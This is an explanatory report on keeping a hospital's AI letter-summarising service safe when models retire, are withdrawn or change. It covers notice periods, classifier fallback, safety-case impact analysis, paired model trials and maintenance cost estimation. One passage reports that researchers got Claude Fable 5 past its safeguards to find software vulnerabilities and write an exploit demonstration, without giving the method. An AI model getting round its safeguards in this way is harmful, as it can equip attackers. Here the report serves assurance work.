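### Ninety days of work and sixty days of notice

Suppose the hospital needs 90 days for re-assurance, which is the analysis, testing and approval that a changed system must pass before the hospital may rely on its safety case again. With six months' notice, the hospital finishes about three months early. With three months' notice, it finishes a day or two early, and with 60 days' notice, it finishes 30 days late.

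This assumes that the first candidate passes. If the hospital rejects it after 60 days and starts again with another, it needs 150 days in total. That fits within six months but exceeds a 60-day notice period by 90 days.

During the 30-day overrun, about 6,000 letters would normally go to the model. The hospital has several choices:

- **Staff write every summary.** At four minutes a letter, this takes about 93 extra hours a week, or 400 hours in total.
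- **The new model writes the summaries and staff compare each one with its letter.** At two minutes a letter, this takes about 200 hours, and the comparisons also count as test results. Staff become the main safeguard, so the hospital has to show that they notice omissions.
- **The old model runs for longer**, on another host or on capacity that the hospital reserves.
- **The new model handles only the kinds of letter the hospital has already tested**, and staff summarise the rest.
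- **The hospital switches on day 60 and finishes its tests later.** This is the cheapest choice, and it would put 6,000 summaries from a model without a valid safety case in front of clinicians.

The hospital can avoid the overrun by starting before the developer gives notice. If it used Claude Opus 5.5, it could count back 90 days from the earliest retirement date and begin by 24 June 2027. Anthropic might keep the model running for longer, but doing the work earlier than necessary would be a small loss compared with 400 hours of typing.

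### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. By the end of Friday 12 June, nobody outside Anthropic could use either version.

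Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, even inside the United States.

The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A National Law Review article describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

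The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company called the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding.

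This account comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in the matter. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the government's case is hard to judge. Whoever was right, a hospital using the model for referral letters would have lost it because of an unrelated cybersecurity finding, and could not have foreseen this from its own tests.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, while customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait longer.

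If the hospital had depended on Fable 5, it would have lost the model for 12 working days. Staff would have had to write roughly 3,360 extra summaries, or 224 hours of work.

A careful hospital would still have been testing Fable 5 three days after its release, not depending on it. But the government could issue the same kind of order against a model that hospitals have used for a year. The National Law Review article also highlights companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically. Such a company could have switched to Fable 5 on the Tuesday and lost access to it on the Friday.

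### What had changed when Fable 5 came back

Fable 5 returned under the same name with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system Anthropic had trained to look for dangerous requests and outputs and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

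The biology safeguards mattered more to a hospital. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). That day it announced a more precise classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to another model) by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference when they asked about symptoms or lab results, and said that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. By then, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5.

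Referral letters are full of symptoms and laboratory results. Suppose half of the hospital's letters triggered the classifier in July and its software accepted the fallback. Opus 4.8 would then have written half of the summaries that the hospital recorded as Fable 5's. If the August change reduced that share by 85%, Fable 5 would have written more than 92% of the summaries after the change, and Opus 5 the rest. The July test results would describe a mixture of models that no longer existed, even though the hospital had called "claude-fable-5" throughout.

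The safeguards changed again in September with the successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Each of these changes made the model more useful, but a deployer would still have had to check its figures each time.

### An order to the deployer

In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. This was also a withdrawal, but the order was addressed to the deployers, and the models themselves remained available.

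Bove reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A federally run hospital could therefore have lost its summariser because of a dispute about surveillance and warfare.

An order to give up all of Anthropic's products covers more than the export controls did. In June, a customer could move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. An agency under the broader order could not use another Claude model, and changing hosts would not have helped. Monitoring the API would give no warning, because nothing about the service changes. The hospital needs someone who keeps track of legal changes and has the authority to switch the summariser off.

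The June order could have affected deployers in a similar way. The National Law Review article warns that a company may break export rules if its own tools pass requests from foreign employees to a controlled model. It advises companies to look for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still lead to the model, and to keep records of when access stopped and which substitute they used.

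### Why automatic fallback is a hazard

Automatic fallback keeps a service running by switching to a different model. A model the hospital has not tested may then write summaries for clinicians, possibly without anyone noticing.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the API returns a response that looks successful to ordinary software but has a field marking it as a refusal. The response may be empty or contain the beginning of an answer that the classifier cut off, and Anthropic tells customers to discard these partial answers. If the hospital's software checked only for error codes, it could show a clinician half a summary with the allergy line missing. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes refusals as "materially higher" on that model than on earlier Claude models, so the hospital could not treat them as rare.

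A customer can ask the API to retry a refused request on another model. By default, Anthropic chooses that model according to the reason for the refusal. It does not publish the routing for each model and may change its recommendations. The customer can instead specify up to three fallback models, which Anthropic suggests for customers who want to use a model they have already qualified. Either way, the response includes the name of the model that answered.

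Suppose that the classifier declines 20% of the hospital's letters and an untested substitute model summarises them. Of the 280 letters a week that mention an allergy and would normally go to the main model, 56 now go to the substitute. If the substitute omits the allergy from 1 in 4 of these, and the main model from 1 in 10 of the rest, weekly omissions rise from 28 to about 36. If the automatic check also flags only 80% of the substitute's omissions, about 4.5 omissions a week reach clinicians, including those from letters that staff summarise, compared with a target of two.

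The classifier also selects letters by topic. After the August change, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology and toxicology to another model. Most of the substitute's summaries might therefore be for patients with serious infections or poisoning, and an average omission rate across all letters would hide a high rate among these patients.

Automatic fallback does not protect against a withdrawal either. Anthropic's API triggers it only when a safety classifier refuses a request, and returns overload and server errors to the customer unchanged. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for a testing tool, noted in mid-2026 that the cloud versions on Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure ignored the fallback setting.

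Microsoft's automatic upgrades have the same effect when a model retires. For standard deployment types, Microsoft replaces the old version itself, region by region, on a schedule it publishes in advance. It may do so before customers in a region can get the new version separately, so the hospital might be unable to test the new model beforehand on the servers that will run it. A failed call would be safer, because the letter would go to staff.

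The hospital can make fallback safe by listing only models it has assured and checking the model named in each response against that list. Its software should reject responses from any other model and send the letter to staff.

### Why developers retire models

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring models include declining use, reliability, and making it easier for developers to choose a model.

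These reasons are understandable, but they concern the developer's whole business. A model that few customers still use may be the one for which a hospital has its best evidence. Anthropic acknowledges some of the downsides of retiring models, including that users who value a particular model have to switch to another and that researchers can no longer study it.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This allows it to make a model available again, which it hopes to do at some point, but the promise does not guarantee customers continued access. If a patient were harmed, an investigator could ask Anthropic to run the old model on the letter it had summarized, but Anthropic has not committed to doing so. Even then, the old weights might not reproduce the summary, because the filters and serving software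 would have changed.

### Preparing for the loss of a model

| Remedy | Planned retirement | Sudden withdrawal of one model | Ban on all the developer's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model from the same developer, assured in advance | Helps until it retires too | Helps if the order does not cover it | No help |
| Second model from another developer, assured in advance | Helps | Helps | Helps |
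| Manual process | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Dedicated capacity after shutdown | Helps for a time | No help | No help |
| Longer notice by contract | Helps | No help | No help |
| Escrow of the weights | Helps only if the contract covers retirement | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
| The developer's promise to preserve weights | No promised access | No help | No help |

A second model from another developer gives the widest protection, but the hospital has to build a second body of evidence, with a separate prompt and separate figures for the check, and repeat the work when that model changes or retires. The hospital could send the second model 5% of the main model's letters, or 70 a week. This would keep the account active and produce about 700 summaries a year of letters that mention an allergy. The hospital should also arrange enough capacity beforehand, because many other customers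 may turn to the same substitute after a withdrawal.

The manual process doesn't depend on the models. If staff overlook 1 allergy in 200, they would omit about two a week from the 400 letters that mention one, which just meets the target. But that error rate comes from people who summarise 600 letters a week. If they suddenly had to summarise 2,000 and overlooked 1 in 100, the omissions would double to about four a week. The hospital therefore needs trained staff it can call on at short notice, and should occasionally practise the switch for a day.

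**Dedicated capacity.** The hospital gains time to finish re-assurance if it can arrange to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to do this by reserving capacity. On Bedrock, customers can make a private arrangement with the model's provider. The hospital has to negotiate early, because AWS does not sell new reserved capacity for a model in the Legacy state. At Databricks, reserved capacity extends a model's life, but those endpoints also fail on their own retirement date.

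The hospital could also ask for longer notice in its contract. With 120 days instead of 60, it could complete 90 days of work with a month to spare. A single customer may struggle to get this from a large developer, and no contract can oblige a company to ignore a government order. The hospital can still ask the developer to tell it immediately about any order that affects the service, and to warn it before restoring a model with different safeguards.

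In escrow, a third party holds a copy of a supplier's software and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, such as the supplier going out of business. A developer of a closed model has strong reasons to refuse it, because the weights are among its most valuable secrets and a thief could misuse them. Even if the developer agreed, the hospital would need suitable chips, the serving software and people who could run them. A government that had banned the model would probably not let the escrow agent release it.

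## Keeping the safety case valid after a change

When a model is retired or begins to behave differently, the hospital has to find the claims in its safety case that depend on that model. It does not have to rewrite the whole case, because many claims don't. Even a short safety case has dozens of links between claims, tests and assumptions, and people who trace them from memory will miss some, so engineers use a procedure called change impact analysis.

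### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a procedure whose terms later researchers still use. They draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top claim above, the evidence at the bottom, and context and assumptions at the sides. Lines show what supports what. The work has a damage phase, which finds what the change has undermined, and a recovery phase, which repairs it. With the approval that the hospital needs at the end, it comes to six steps:

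1. Record what changed, when, and how the hospital found out.
2. Find the evidence, assumptions and requirements that the change touches directly.
3. Follow the links from these to every claim that the change might affect.
4. Decide which of those claims still hold.
5. Repair the rest, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.
6. Get approval from someone who has the authority to refuse it.

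A change is easy to record if the developer announces it, but some changes happen unannounced. On some British trains, a buzzer warns the driver after the train passes a signal at danger. Kelly and McDermid point out that if the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. A safety case that relied on their reaction would then be wrong, even though no equipment had changed. The hospital's staff could develop the same habit with the allergy check, which raises far more false alarms than real ones.

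If a piece of evidence in the diagram fails, every claim that rests on it is in doubt, and so are the claims above those. If an item of context changes, the doubt also spreads to the claims below it, because they inherit that context. The identity of the model snapshot is an item of context, so changing the model puts every claim below that item in doubt.

These rules deliberately mark everything that a change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend that the engineer record the reason for deciding that a marked claim still holds. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the engineer examined the claim or overlooked it.

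Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. Somebody then finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The claim about the code loses its support, but the tests still support the 5-second claim with a wide margin. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone repairing it, or correct the tool and repeat the analysis. Kelly and McDermid think the last option is probably best. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update that figure and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

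Other repairs are to weaken a claim, narrow the conditions under which it holds, find new evidence or redesign the system. Each repair is also a change. If the hospital rewrote its prompt to make a new model list allergies more reliably, the new format might confuse the automatic check, so the hospital would have to trace the effects of the new prompt too.

### Containing the damage

Impact analysis saves work only if somebody has recorded what each piece of evidence depends on. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration it came from, its expiry date and its dependencies. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For the hospital, such a register would give the following results.

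| Evidence | New snapshot | New prompt | New version of the check | New patient-record system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's omission rate on test letters | Repeat | Repeat | Keep | Keep |
| Share of the model's omissions that the check flags | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Count of omissions that get through the whole system | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Trial of how reliably staff correct flagged summaries | Repeat if flags increase | Repeat if flags increase | Repeat if flags increase | Repeat if the screen changes |
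| Audit of allergies that staff overlook when they write summaries | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Test that the summariser cannot write to the patient database | Keep | Keep | Keep | Repeat |

An argument diagram can miss links between two pieces of evidence. The hospital measured the check's success on omissions it had collected while testing the model. An error in those tests would therefore also make the figure for the check unreliable, but no line in the diagram joins the two. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record such links separately.

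The hospital cannot list the version of a filter it cannot see, but it can set an expiry date for its evidence. Using log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 changes a year. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance that something has changed since a test is about 19% after three months and 58% after a year.

Safety margins also limit how much of the safety case a change affects. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to a crumple zone, which absorbs an impact before it reaches the rest of the car. Under the hospital's assumption M1, the model may omit the allergy from up to 1 in 10 summaries of letters that mention one. If the old model omitted it from 6% and the new one omits it from 8%, M1 still holds, and this change doesn't require revising the claims above it. The hospital has no margin higher up in the argument, because by its own figures two omissions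 a week reach clinicians, which is the most the target allows.

A second line of evidence protects a claim only if it does not depend on the same thing as the first. The reactor's 5-second claim was protected by independent evidence of this kind. The hospital also has two lines of evidence for its target: the separate rates for the model and the check, and the count for the whole system. But both come from the same snapshot, so it loses both when the snapshot is retired.

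### Safety cases with built-in alarms

Impact analysis starts when somebody notices a change. A living, or dynamic, safety case includes measurements and rules that prompt somebody to start the analysis. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for advanced AI. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal links claims to live measurements and partly automates the revision of the safety case. The paper demonstrates the proposal on a safety case template about cyberattacks.

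In January 2026, Lee and colleagues included a "continuous-evolution" pattern among their reusable arguments. Its top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a named update. The pattern supports this claim with a formal procedure for making and reversing changes, a comparison with the previous version, measurements that stay within limits set beforehand, and a record of who approved the revised safety case. The hospital could adopt most of this, but it can return to an earlier model only until the developer retires that model.

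Engineers call the measurements safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) separates leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, which record outcomes. A bad value of a leading indicator should reduce confidence in the related claim immediately. Outcomes accumulate slowly, so engineers take them into account at each scheduled reassessment. For the hospital, the weekly number of omissions that the check catches is a leading indicator. One lagging indicator is the number of omissions that staff find when they compare a sample of delivered summaries with the original letters.

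Each indicator needs a threshold. The check catches about 27 omissions in an ordinary week. If the hospital set an alarm at 40, chance alone would trigger it about once every three years. If the model began to omit allergies from 20% of the relevant summaries instead of 10%, the alarm would go off in about 98% of weeks. A rise to 15% would trigger it in only about half of weeks. The hospital also needs a lower limit, because a sudden fall to 10 omissions a week could mean that the model had improved or that it had begun to make omissions the check does not detect.

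The three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose for developers could also tell a deployer when to act:

- If a model's abilities or refusals change substantially (the capability trigger), the hospital would start a full re-assurance.
- If its answers to a fixed set of prompts move too far from earlier ones (the drift trigger), the hospital would repeat its allergy tests.
- If somebody changes a filter, a standing instruction, a tool or the routing (the component trigger), the hospital would trace the change through the safety case.

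Abraham and Bucknall give developers the heaviest duty, a new evaluation, when a change meets the capability trigger, which makes sense for dangerous abilities. But the hospital should rank changes by the safety-case claims they affect, because a new filter that cuts off medication lists could matter more to it than a large improvement in mathematics.

Nobody can yet say exactly where the thresholds should lie. Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative numbers, and point out that existing rules use phrases such as "material change" without clear behavioural limits. The European Commission gives an indicative compute threshold, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every certificate list the model version, safety configuration and form of deployment it covers, along with the changes that would require a new evaluation. It also acknowledges that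 there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate.

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore lists the authority to suspend a system among the things a justification should specify. At the hospital, someone with that authority needs to be available whenever the summariser runs.

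### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The first final version dates from December 2024, according to Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The final version covers AI-enabled software in general, while the draft covered only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

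A predetermined change control plan describes the planned modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some changes outside the plan still need a new application.

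This arrangement suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model, because the manufacturer knows what it intends to change. It fits poorly when the model belongs to somebody else. The hospital could say only one thing about the next modification, that the developer will replace the model at some point. A regulator could assess very little from that, and the hospital could hardly assess the impact either.

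The hospital could instead seek advance approval for its own procedure for testing replacement models. The procedure would state how many letters a model must summarise, how many omissions the hospital would tolerate and what happens if the model fails. The regulator would then approve the test rather than each new model. This might work for a planned retirement, but not for a silent update, which affects patients before the hospital can run the test. The FDA has not yet decided how to treat such changes.

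Developers may eventually be able to prove that an update preserves a certain property. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region of parameter values around the model's current ones within which the model always meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If further training moves the parameters out of this region, their method moves them back inside. The updated model then meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it. They tested the method on small image-recognition tasks, on hate speech classification and on adapting a model to several languages.

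Only someone who has the weights can compute this region or move a model back into it, so the developer can use the method but the hospital cannot. Even the developer would need letters like the hospital's, because the guarantee covers only the requirement and the kind of data used in the calculation. The guarantee would not carry over to a successor with a different architecture, because its parameters would be different. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed the method because testing everything again after an update is often too slow or expensive, or requires data that nobody can obtain, but for now the hospital has no alternative to testing.

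### Running two models on the same letters

The developer has now announced that it will retire the hospital's snapshot and has recommended a successor. The hospital keeps its evidence about access rights and about the summaries that staff write, and repeats its tests of the model, the check and the whole system. It starts with stored letters for which it already knows the patients' allergies, so that it can reject a bad candidate with little effort.

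For the next two weeks, both models summarise the same incoming letters, but clinicians see only the old model's summaries. Staff list the allergies in each letter once and compare both summaries with the list. Of the 2,800 letters, 560 mention a drug allergy.

| | New model lists the allergy | New model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model lists the allergy | 480 | 24 |
| Old model omits it | 40 | 16 |

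The old model omitted 56 allergies and the new one 40, or about 7%. That rate is low enough to support M1 with 95% confidence. A hospital that compared only the averages would probably switch.

The table also shows 24 letters on which the new model failed and the old one succeeded. Averages don't show such failures, because two models that each omit 56 allergies have the same average whether they fail on the same 56 letters or on 112 different ones. New failures matter because the hospital designed its check around the old model's mistakes. In this trial, the check flags 53 of the old model's 56 omissions but only 32 of the new model's 40, because more of the new omissions involve allergies missing from the patient record. The number of omissions that get past the check therefore rises from 3 to 8, even though the new model makes fewer mistakes.

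Some of the 24 new failures may be due to chance, since a model can give different summaries of the same letter. The hospital can estimate how many by running the old model twice. If the old model fails in the second run on 10 letters that it got right in the first, the hospital can expect about 10 apparent new failures even without changing the model.

Pairing the results also lets the hospital compare the averages more precisely. The 496 letters on which both models succeeded or both failed do not show which model is better, so the hospital applies McNemar's test to the other 64. If the models were equally good, each of these letters would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 would occur about 6% of the time. If each model had summarised different letters, the hospital would have needed nearly 40% more letters per model to measure the difference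 as precisely.

In Lee and colleagues' continuous-evolution pattern, a new version passes the comparison if it shows no statistically significant degradation from the previous one. This is a weak requirement if the test is small. Suppose the hospital tried 50 letters, and the old model failed on 5 and the new one on 10, with 2 letters on which both failed. The new model alone failed on 8 letters and the old model alone on 3. That difference is not statistically significant, so the new model would pass even though the number of omissions doubled. Lee and colleagues use a better rule in their pattern for systems without known right answers, where the tester must show with stated confidence that any deterioration is smaller than a set margin. For the hospital, that margin must be small enough to keep the whole system within its target.

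### Accepting, restricting or suspending the model

The hospital should decide before the trial which results would lead to which decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* distinguishes evidence that supports a bounded use from evidence that is insufficient, in which case the organisation should gather more, narrow the use or withhold reliance. The hospital could use these rules:

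| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole system meets the target with 95% confidence, and no type of letter does much worse than the rest | Accept the new model |
| The failures are mostly in letters that the software can recognise beforehand | Restrict the model: staff summarise those letters, and the hospital tests the rest again |
| The failures are scattered, or staff cannot keep up with the corrections | Suspend the change: the old model continues until it retires, and staff write the summaries after that if no other candidate has passed |

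Based on the trial, 4 of the new model's omissions would get past the check each week. Letters that staff summarise add 0.6, so the total would be more than twice the target. The hospital examines the 8 omissions that got past the check and finds that 7 came from one clinic, whose letters mention allergies in a footnote. The model receives 60 letters a week from that clinic. Staff can summarise these in four hours, which would leave one uncorrected omission from the model in two weeks.

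This figure is biased in the restricted system's favor, because the hospital chose the restriction after seeing the results, and removing the worst group always improves the average. The hospital therefore tests the restricted system on new letters. Under the rule for tests that tolerate some failures, the result would support the target with 95% confidence if there were at most 3 uncorrected omissions in 7,752 letters. The test takes about four weeks, so the two trials together use roughly half of the 90 days the hospital allows for re-assurance.

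The lack of margin is now a practical problem. The restricted system would let through about 1.2 omissions a week, including those from letters that staff summarise. This is well below the target of two, but the system has only about a one in three chance of passing the test. The hospital can improve its chances by having the model read the letters that staff summarise and flag any allergy the staff left out. If the model catches 9 out of 10 of these omissions, the total falls to about 0.6 a week, and the chance of passing rises to about 80%. This assumes that the model and the staff do not tend to overlook the same allergies.

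The hospital will sometimes have to suspend a model already in use. Suspending it would not correct the summaries it has already written. The remedies in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* include a new assessment, correction of records derived from the faulty output, and notice to people who received it. If the model last passed its test three weeks earlier, the hospital would have about 4,200 summaries to check. It could start with those for patients who have not yet had their appointments.

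### Why test letters wear out

A regression set is a fixed collection of test cases that an organisation reruns after every change. The hospital's set would include every letter that an earlier model got wrong. Reusing the set takes little work because the hospital already knows the allergies in each letter, but the results become less informative with repeated use.

One reason is that picking the best of several test results makes the error rate look lower than it is. Suppose the hospital writes ten versions of its prompt, and the model omits the allergy 10% of the time with each. If the hospital tests all ten on the same 100 letters, the best would typically show only about 5 omissions. The hospital would choose that prompt and report a rate of 5%, although the true rate was still 10%. The same problem affects a pass mark. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and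 the hospital tries ten such candidates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

The set may also stop resembling current letters, as clinics change their templates and doctors prescribe new drugs. If the letters or their summaries end up in a developer's training data, a later model might do well on them without doing better on other letters.

Abraham and Bucknall warn of a related problem with their own triggers. A developer could optimise a model for the fixed prompts that regulators use, while its behaviour on other prompts drifted. They suggest changing the test sets regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they expect this to reduce the problem rather than solve it.

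The hospital can still use its regression set to check that old failures have not returned. To decide whether to accept a model, it needs letters that were not used to choose the model, the prompt or the restrictions. New letters arrive every day, but somebody has to read each one to establish the right answer.

### How well living safety cases work in practice

Most research on safety case maintenance presents methods without showing that they make systems safer. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviewed 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020, which described 26 approaches. Only eight approaches automatically traced the indirect effects of a change, and only two measured the size of its impact. Seventeen could flag parts of a safety case that the change had not affected. Engineers in industry still did the work by hand, which was expensive and led to errors. The review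 also links poor handling of changes to past accidents and vehicle recalls, but it does not show that any of the 26 approaches would have prevented those accidents.

Some tools have since matured. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, describes the Evidential Tool Bus, which produces a new timestamped assurance record whenever engineers patch a system. The paper places it at technology readiness level 5 to 6 on a nine-point scale, meaning roughly that it works in realistic trials but lacks a record of routine operation. The tool suits organisations that can see their own patches. If the hospital used it, the record would show that the snapshot had changed but not how.

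Monitoring is further advanced than the safety cases it is supposed to support. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites ACR Assess-AI, a programme that monitors imaging AI in several healthcare facilities after deployment. It also describes work in which monitoring triggers new safety evaluations and updates the evidence for certification. The imaging programme is the closest of these precedents to the hospital's situation and suggests that hospitals can collect the necessary data, but it does not show that anyone revises a safety case correctly when the data change.

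Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested the components of *R-BED* in practice and that its worked example uses synthetic data. The paper ends with seven hypotheses for others to test. None of these works tests whether organisations that maintain living safety cases notice dangerous updates sooner, or harm fewer people, than organisations that do not. Several hospitals using the same model could run such a test. Some could follow their usual practice while others added indicators and triggers, and all of them could count the omissions that reached clinicians after each update.

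## Estimating the cost of maintenance

The hospital's two trials of its replacement model covered 10,552 letters. At two minutes a letter, staff would spend about 352 hours reading them, or 44 eight-hour days. They would not change any code in that time, so budgeting for the summariser as ordinary software would leave out most of the work.

### Why the amount of changed code is a poor guide

Many methods for estimating maintenance effort start from how much code programmers change. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, derived an early one from data on 63 projects. *The Software Maintenance Project Effort Estimation Model* (2003) explains that his rule multiplies the original development effort by the share of the code that changes in a year. If the summariser took 20 person-months to build and the hospital changes 5% of its code each year, the rule gives an estimate of one person-month of maintenance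 a year.

Boehm's later model, COCOMO II, is more detailed but keeps the same principle. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the basic formula:

Effort in person-months = 2.94 × sizeᴱ × effort multipliers

Size is in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E reflects how efficiency changes with project size, and the multipliers adjust for the project's other characteristics. The researchers fitted the model to 161 projects. For maintenance, they count only the lines that programmers add or modify, and increase this figure if the code is unfamiliar and hard to follow.

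When the hospital moves to a new snapshot of the model, it may have to change only the one line that identifies the snapshot. If E is 1 and the multipliers make no difference, COCOMO II predicts about 27 minutes of work, at 152 hours to the person-month.

The cost model suits software that programmers can read. The manual cites data that programmers spend 47% of maintenance effort on understanding the software they are about to modify. The hospital cannot read the closed-weight model, so the hospital's maintenance effort depends mainly on the number of test letters.

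COCOMO II makes some allowance for bought-in software. It sets the share of changed design and code to zero, but allows up to 8% for assessing the product and up to 100% for integrating and testing it. The 100% is relative to the normal effort for software of comparable size. But lines of code are not a sensible measure of a language model's size, because its behaviour comes mainly from its weights.

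### COCOTS and the work around a bought-in product

Boehm's group at the University of Southern California designed a separate model, COCOTS, for software that a buyer cannot edit. *COCOTS (COnstructive COTS) Software Integration Cost Model* (Boehm, 1998) divides the work into four parts.

| Part | How COCOTS estimates the effort | The hospital's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Number of candidates × average effort to filter one, plus the effort to assess the remaining candidates on each attribute | Comparing models on omissions, price and contract terms |
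| Tailoring | Number of products at each of five levels of complexity × average effort at that level | Writing the prompt and choosing the settings |
| Glue code, which connects the product to the rest of the system | A × [size × (1 + breakage)]ᴮ × 13 multipliers | The software that sends letters and reads the replies |
| Effects of vendor releases | Effort to build the application × share of its code that releases break × an adjustment factor | Rewriting the allergy check after the model's output format changes |

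Breakage is the share of the glue code that programmers have to redo because the requirements or the product changed. A is a constant fitted to past projects, and B depends on the quality of the system's architecture. The multipliers cover factors such as the product's maturity, the supplier's support and the reliability the system needs.

Suppose the hospital filters five models at one day each, then spends 13 days assessing each of two finalists. Assessment takes 31 days. If the application took 100 days to build and vendor releases break 10% of it, the simple formula adds another 10 days. Boehm also gives a more detailed version:

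Extra effort = application effort × [(1 + b ÷ (1 + r))ˢ − 1] × adjustment factor

Here b is the share of code that vendor releases break, r is the share that programmers redo for other reasons, and s is an exponent from COCOMO II. With b at 10%, r at zero, s at 1.15 and no adjustment, the extra effort is 11.6 days.

COCOTS describes the hospital's work better than a count of changed lines does, but some of its measures fit poorly. For example, it rates tailoring by the number of settings, scripts, screens and user profiles. A language model with a dozen settings and one prompt would rate "very low" on most of these, even if the hospital needed weeks to find a prompt that made the model list every allergy.

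The bigger limitation is that COCOTS estimates only the cost of development. Its formula for vendor releases covers only those that arrive while the buyer is still building the system. Boehm left operation and maintenance for later, and his outline of an extended model includes a yearly maintenance term but no formula for it. Brown (2007), in a presentation on estimating tools from the same university, warns that the COCOTS calculation omits even the effects of vendor releases.

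The data are also thin. *Managing COTS Integration for High Integrity Systems* (Clark, 2003) reports that researchers calibrated COCOTS on 20 projects, 11 of them safety-critical. Nine of those 11 were for air traffic management, air-to-ground communication or radar at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Clark ends the presentation by asking for more data.

### What maintainers of bought-in software found

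Clark reports that maintainers spent a lot of time analysing how an upgrade would affect their systems. The complexity of maintenance also seemed to grow faster than the number of products, and running several configurations made this much worse. The hospital could have this problem if it added a second model to check the first and a third for scanned letters, because each would have its own retirement date.

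The safety-critical projects treated even operating systems as a risk, and some assessed them before purchase or bought their source code. The other projects almost never mentioned operating systems when the researchers asked about bought-in products. The cost of maintaining a component therefore depends partly on what could happen if it fails, so a company that summarises restaurant reviews could switch to the hospital's new model in an afternoon.

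Some project teams froze every bought-in product at its current version and bought the source code of the critical ones, neither of which a deployer of a closed model can do. Other teams put a wrapper, a layer of their own code, around a product so that they could replace it without changing the rest of the system. Clark quotes a team whose application did not depend on what kind of database was behind its wrapper.

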